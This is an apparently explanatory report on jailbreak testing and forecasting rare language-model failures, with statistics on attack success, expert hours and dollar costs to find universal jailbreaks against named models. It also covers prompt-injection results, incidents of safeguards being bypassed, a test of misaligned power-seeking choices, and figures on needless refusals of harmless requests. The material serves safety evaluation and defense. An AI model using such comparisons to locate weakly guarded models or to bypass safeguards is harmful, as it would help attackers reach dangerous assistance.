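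Multiplying $k$ by $r$ gives the average number of failures, which is close to the chance of at least one failure only when that average is small. With a million uses a day, this model would fail once a day on average but have no failures on 37% of days.

Failures in use often come in clusters, for example when thousands of agents read the same malicious web page. If the failures in this example came in batches of 100, the failure rate would be the same, but about 1% of days would have 100 failures and the rest would have none.

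Repeated attacks are not independent either. The table compares the results for Opus 4.5 with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. If each attempt succeeded 7.8% of the time on 60% of the targets and never on the rest, the three success rates would be 4.7%, 33.5% and 60.0%, close to the measured ones. In general, if target $i$ has success probability $r_i$ and the average is $\bar r$, then the average of $1-(1-r_i)^k$ is never more than $1-(1-\bar r)^k$, the success rate over $k$ attempts if all targets were equally hard. Attackers who learn from their failures raise the success rate over repeated attempts.

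A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts allowed and the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt.

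### Forecasting failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had appeared. Their method relies on a model being able to give different answers to the same query.

They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that draws a refusal in one test may still have an elicitation probability of 1%, so developers learn much more from this probability than from a single pass or fail.

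Next, they look at how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. It is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score,

$$\psi_i=-\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the upper end of this plot should be close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. A straight line means that

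$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $c$, so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, which is a third closer to zero. The forecast moves it another third closer to zero each time the queries considered become ten times rarer.

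| Queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

From the extended line, Jones and colleagues forecast three things: the highest elicitation probability in the deployment, the share of queries above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once. The last of these is

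$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. It can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad response. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

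A separate test used 100,000 sets of developer instructions and multiple-choice questions where one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Error, highest scores only | Error, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful answers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
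| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful answers | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that led to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Larger tests reduced the error. For the highest elicitation probability, the average error was about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 1.3 with 1,000. The researchers report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the 1.7, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

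A smaller test was closer to what developers want to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for the key word. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether any query would cause a failure in more than half of its responses.

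These results are good evidence that small tests provide useful information about rarer failures. The evidence is much weaker for deployments with billions of queries, because predicting failures there would require extrapolating several orders of magnitude further than anyone has checked.

### Why retraining can spoil a forecast

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. The forecast also assumes that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the straight line to continue.

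After a model is retrained on its worst test queries, the test queries no longer represent the ones it will receive in deployment. In the invented example, suppose that developers train the model to refuse the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, that this repairs only those ten, and that they then measure the same 1,000 queries again. The deployment is almost exactly as risky as before, because almost none of its queries are among the ten. The highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000 queries is still about 1.7%, but a new line through the ten highest remaining scores would give a forecast of about 0.002%, roughly 1,000 times too low.

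Developers can avoid this error by testing the retrained model on new queries from the same source. Even then, if retraining removes the common failures but leaves a rare kind, the highest scores may no longer follow a straight line. If the remaining kind occurs once in 50,000 queries, a test of 1,000 will probably not include it, and the highest scores will not reflect it. After retraining, attackers may also switch to inputs that the original source rarely produces.

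### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small language models would choose a particular next token on inputs drawn from an exactly specified distribution. The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, simple sampling would usually produce no examples of the token.

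They tested four methods of two types. Two used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. One of these favored tokens that pushed the model towards the target output, and the other searched by repeatedly changing an existing input. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one, where each input that causes it is 100,000 times more likely. About 50 of 500 samples then produce the output. Each counts as 1/100,000, so the estimate is $50/100{,}000/500$, or one in a million. Developers can't make this correction for failures found by human red-teamers.

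The other two methods ran the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to its internal activity or its scores for each token, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the rare output. They did not need to find an input that caused it. Importance sampling gave the best results, but these two methods also beat simple sampling.

Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower such an estimate is a more general form of adversarial training. If the estimate comes from a search for failing inputs, lowering it means training on the inputs it finds. An estimate based on the model's internal activity could also guide training against failures that nobody has found.

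Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates using known answers, which developers of a real system would not have. One of the methods based on internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into three successive steps, each with a 1% chance. This method was often more accurate, but the method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

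Most other recent work estimates how often a fixed prompt produces a bad response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking only one response per prompt can miss many failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the model gave 10,000 random responses to each.

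To estimate such probabilities from fewer responses, they changed each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Rewording a request, even without trying to break the model, could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to a model called Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words. The researchers also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results.

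Newer methods can estimate the probability of rarer events or need less preparation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, without needing examples of it. On small models, this method estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest test, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than simple sampling. Liu and colleagues' method needs no extra training. It pauses the model partway through writing many responses, continues more copies of those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and adjusts how much each response counts so that the estimate stays correct on average.

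The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. Its paper *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that were sometimes accurate to within 30% for probabilities 100 times too small to sample with the same computing budget. So far, this works only for simple, untrained networks with random weights.

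None of these methods yet gives a failure rate in use, because they start from fixed prompts or artificial inputs. But they could already make retests after a repair more informative. Suppose an attack worked on 1% of tries before retraining. Whether it now works once in 10,000 tries or once in a million, 500 retests will probably show no failures. A rare-event estimate could distinguish the two rates. Angell and colleagues' method requires a reliable way to recognize harmful responses and access to the model's weights, which the developer has.

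### What a developer can claim after a red-team exercise

A valid claim specifies the model version, the people or inputs it was tested on, and the budget. The table gives invented examples.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Twenty testers work for ten hours each and find 35 confirmed failures | These failures exist, and people with similar skill, access and time can find them |
| None of 60 attackers, picked at random from a larger group, succeeds within four hours | With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of that group would succeed within four hours |
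| Reviewers find no failures in 3,000 random samples of ordinary use | With 95% confidence, the failure rate during that period was below 0.1%, for failures that the reviewers would recognize |

The unit in the second row is the attacker, because one person's attempts are too alike to count as independent. Sixty people who each make 50 attempts therefore count as 60 observations, not 3,000. The result also does not cover people who have four weeks, or what happens once one successful attacker publishes a method.

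Developers sometimes limit their claims in this way. In its system card, Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the model with extra safeguards. The strength of that claim depends on how hard people searched. Records of real use can provide further evidence. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic disputed the claim. SecurityWeek reports that the company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can miss harmful use that looks innocent.

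Retraining makes all these results out of date, because they describe a model that users no longer have. A held-out exercise tests the final version with a budget fixed in advance and new attackers whose earlier work was not used in training. Suppose that 30 of 60 newcomers break the old model within four hours, and 12 of another 60, assigned at random, break the retrained one. The success rate is 50% for the old model and 20% for the retrained one, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 14 to 46 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the repairs work against people whose attacks were not used in training.

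Showing whether users benefit requires a separate, large sample of ordinary use. If retraining cuts the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, reviewing 100,000 uses of each version would find about ten failures before and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The injury-classifier project had the same problem. Reviewers should also count refusals of harmless requests, which are usually common enough to measure with a much smaller sample.

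A held-out exercise stays valid only while its results stay out of training and out of the choice of which version to release. Suppose that developers retrain a model ten times without making it any safer, and that about 5% of attackers could break each version. Each exercise with 60 new attackers has a 5% chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one of the ten comes out clean is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

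Developers who stop testing at the first clean result and report only that result would make the model look safer than it is. They can avoid this by reporting every exercise, or by choosing the final version and then testing it once with people who have not attacked any earlier version.

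## Deployed language models: effort to break them and speed of repair

*Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, is among the best public records of how hard released language models are to break. The institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023 and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. However, the work needed to find a universal jailbreak varied enormously.

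### Hours of expert work

The institute recorded how long its experts took to develop a strong universal jailbreak. The table combines those figures with one from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025).

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
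| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of harmful request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold increase. The experts broke the older model using a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new and complex attack to break the newer one. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, on 98% and 89% of requests respectively.

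The size of the increase is very uncertain if it comes from only one search per model. If search times vary as much as waiting times for random events, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase runs from about 1.1-fold to 1,600-fold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because several companies had added filters and real-time monitoring as well as safety training, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

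The time experts need is also a poor guide to how long other people would need. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Its testers sometimes have help that attackers lack. For example, OpenAI has given them prototypes of its safeguards and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models.

The institute still found universal jailbreaks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for the newest ChatGPT as of that May, probably from the same test.

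### Less protected subjects and less protected models

In the third row of the table, getting a model to assist with biological misuse took 30 times as long as getting the same model to comply with another kind of harmful request. Developers may have worked hardest on biology and left existing failures in other subjects alone. This is a simpler explanation than failure migration, in which stronger protection in biology would have pushed failures into other subjects. Davies attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of harmful requests. The institute adds that some filters cover only one subject, and that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to protect.

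These timings can't completely rule out that failures moved to other subjects. To check, testers would have to attack those subjects on the same model before and after its developers strengthened the protection in biology. But the later results suggest that developers can extend protection to other subjects when they choose to. The six hours for GPT-5.5 concerned cyberattacks, not biology, and OpenAI's newer models have improved on several subjects at once.

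Attackers with a fixed aim can't easily exploit a model's weaker safeguards on other subjects. Someone who wants help with a pathogen, for example, gains nothing from a model that readily writes scam emails. But they can try another company's model.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes running the same automated attacks on four models and estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

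| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

So an attacker who gave up on the strongest models could get similar help from another model for less than a hundredth of the cost. The attacks then move to failures that already existed in that other model. Improving one company's model therefore protects the public less than the company's own tests suggest, unless that model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

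The costs apply only to FAR.AI's tools and to attackers who put in little effort. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break, to assist with cyberattacks.

### A filter that people rarely beat

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that monitor conversations for harmful content. According to the AI Security Institute, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and found only one attack that fully succeeded. If successes come at random, this result implies, at 95% confidence, that people of similar skill would need at least 780 hours per success on average.

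In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against these filters. The method also beat an OpenAI filter, and the institute believes that no earlier automated attack had beaten any of them. Thousands of hours of human testing had therefore measured how hard it was for people to beat the filters with the methods of the time. As with the injury classifier and its attack tool, a better search made the remaining failures easier to find, although the system had not changed.

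### Attack competitions and model generations

In a competition, the same people attack many models, so the results can show whether newer models resist attacks better simply because they are more capable. The AI Security Institute studied this using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Across models from six companies, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to the attacks. Most of the variation must have had other causes, and the institute points to the effort companies put into their defenses.

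OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Gray Swan's tests of two OpenAI models on 1,810 prompt injections selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's own automated attacks suggest a bigger improvement than Gray Swan's test does. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's attacks and its predecessor resisted 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. In Gray Swan's test, the failure rate per attempt fell only about 3.5-fold, assuming the 15 attempts were independent. The two tests used different scenarios, but one likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI had trained Astra with the same general kind of automated attacker that it used in its test.

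### The newest models without their filters

The system card also reports jailbreak tests of Astra with its external filters turned off, which give a better idea of the effect of training the model itself. The table shows how often three successive models refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
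| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement looks larger than it was because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote these prompts to break its earlier models, which is the selection effect described earlier. Astra's own scores are more informative. Half the prompts in each row came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures were on that attacker's prompts, it must have refused at least 83% of them. For severe biological requests, the same reasoning gives at least 96%.

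Before release, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards on and found no significant regressions. New searches found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this automated testing took about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing used by the attackers. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and could see which safeguards had blocked an attack. They found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

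As in the Go experiments, earlier repairs held and a new search found new failures. Unlike in those experiments, finding new failures now seems to take much more work. It's unclear how much more, because OpenAI doesn't report how much work it took to find each one or give a matching figure for the previous model.

The stricter model also refused more harmless questions about biology. In OpenAI's test, needless refusals rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models with safeguards on:

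| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

On broader tests, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so an overall average would hide the additional refusals in the subject that OpenAI had worked to protect. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reduces such refusals by giving vetted users a less restricted service. With that service, Astra completed 92% of requests for code that demonstrates a vulnerability, compared with 2.4% under ordinary access.

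### A race to find each failure

If some failures always remain, much depends on who finds them first. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race for a single failure. Attackers find it at an average rate $a$ and developers at an average rate $m$, with random waiting times. The probability that attackers are first is

$$\frac{a}{a+m}.$$

If the developers are first, they fix the failure before anyone exploits it. If the attackers are first, they can use it until the developers repair it, which takes $1/\mu$ on average, where $\mu$ is the repair rate. Averaged over both outcomes, attackers can use the failure for

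$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{a}{a+m}.$$

If attackers would take an average of 30 days to find a certain jailbreak and developers would take 10, attackers will find it first with probability $(1/30)/(1/30+1/10)=25\%$. The table shows the separate effects of faster discovery and faster repair.

| Developers' average time to find it | Average time to repair it after an attack | Chance that attackers are first | Average time that attackers can use it |
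|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 25% | 2.5 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | 25% | 0.25 days |
| 5 days | 10 days | 14% | 1.4 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | 14% | 0.14 days |

Repairing failures ten times as fast cuts the time attackers have to exploit them by 90%, but it doesn't change the chance that attackers find a failure before developers do. To cut that chance from 25% to 2.5%, developers would have to find failures 13 times as fast. Across 20 failures with a 25% chance each, attackers would almost certainly (99.7%) find at least one first, and even at 2.5% each they would have a 40% chance of doing so.

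Making a model harder to break slows both sides, so it doesn't necessarily change who wins. If everyone needs 40 times as long, attackers still win a quarter of the races that run to the end. But companies often replace their models before then. If this one is in service for $T$ days, the chance that attackers find the failure first during that time is

$$\frac{a}{a+m}\left(1-e^{-(a+m)T}\right).$$

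With $T=90$, this is 25% for the original model and about 6.5% for the one that takes 40 times as long to break. The harder model is safer by a factor of about four, not 40, and it helps only if its replacement doesn't have the same failure. Developers can do better if they slow attackers more than themselves, for example by giving their own testers access that outsiders lack.

### Attackers who weigh the cost

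So far, the attackers' effort has been fixed. Majumdar and Chavan also consider an attacker who gains $v$ for each day that a failure stays usable and pays $c$ per unit of search effort, where each unit adds $r$ to the rate of discovery. This attacker gives up if

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

Faster repair can then prevent attacks as well as shorten them, because it reduces what the attacker can gain. Suppose the attacker in the example chose their effort in this way when repairs took ten days. If repairs took seven days, they would search less, and their chance of winning would fall from 25% to about 10%. If repairs took less than about 5.6 days, they wouldn't search at all.

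More testing by developers may at first make an attacker search harder to keep up, though the attacker's chance of winning still falls. It may also be cheaper for a developer to accept some attacks than to pay for enough testing and repair to deter them all. That calculation includes only the developer's losses, so a developer who follows it will spend too little if most of the harm falls on other people.

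### What slows a repair down

The time to repair a failure includes the time developers take to learn about it. AI Frontiers argues that companies need better channels for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK government's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

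A single example of an attack can be enough for developers to make a repair, as in Peng and colleagues' "Rapid Response" project. OpenAI continuously runs automated attacks on its Atlas browser agent, which raises $m$, and frequently retrains the agent, which raises $\mu$. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a program that investigates and addresses new jailbreaks around the clock.

Developers then have to check that the repair works in the version people use. After the institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times. But The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Until someone repeats the test, nobody knows whether the updates fixed the failure.

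A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how disruptive a repair can be. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, 2026, they took their findings to the US Commerce Department. The government imposed export controls, and within hours two of Anthropic's models were offline for every user. Fable 5 returned 19 days later with a new filter.

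All users lost access within hours, including those using the jailbreak. The filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

The failure may not have justified all this. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the jailbreak relatively simple and said that other models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. The 19 days included negotiations with the government, so they don't show how long the technical repair took.

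### When fast repair is enough

Fast repair works well when harm builds up gradually and people can undo it. If a jailbreak lets spammers use a chatbot to write advertisements, or a hijacked shopping agent places orders that the company can refund, cutting the repair time from ten days to one prevents about 90% of the damage. Developers can reasonably release such a system with undiscovered failures if they monitor its use closely enough to notice them.

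Even one successful attack is too many when the harm is severe and permanent. A developer can't take back a working design for a biological weapon, or a private document that an agent has sent to a stranger. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure. For harms like these, the important measure is the chance that attackers find a failure before the developer does, summed over all the model's failures. Repair afterward doesn't reduce it. Faster repair won't deter these attackers much either, because their gain hardly depends on how long the jailbreak lasts.

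OpenAI argues that a single harmful response about biology is less worrying because an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps. If a project needs $D$ days of help and the time to repair a jailbreak is exponentially distributed with a mean of $1/\mu$ days, the jailbreak lasts long enough with probability $e^{-\mu D}$. For a 30-day project, that probability is about 5% if repairs take ten days on average and practically zero if they take one.

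The argument for fast repair is weaker if an attacker can ask all their questions in one afternoon, which a universal jailbreak makes easier, or can find another jailbreak when the first stops working. Developers who rely on fast repair against such projects therefore also need to detect and block suspicious accounts, so that an attacker can't start again.

Delaying attackers has some value even if they eventually succeed. The AI Security Institute points out that strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and others time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. But developers can't quickly repair models with downloadable weights, because people who already have a copy can keep using it, and a jailbreak that works on that copy will work indefinitely.
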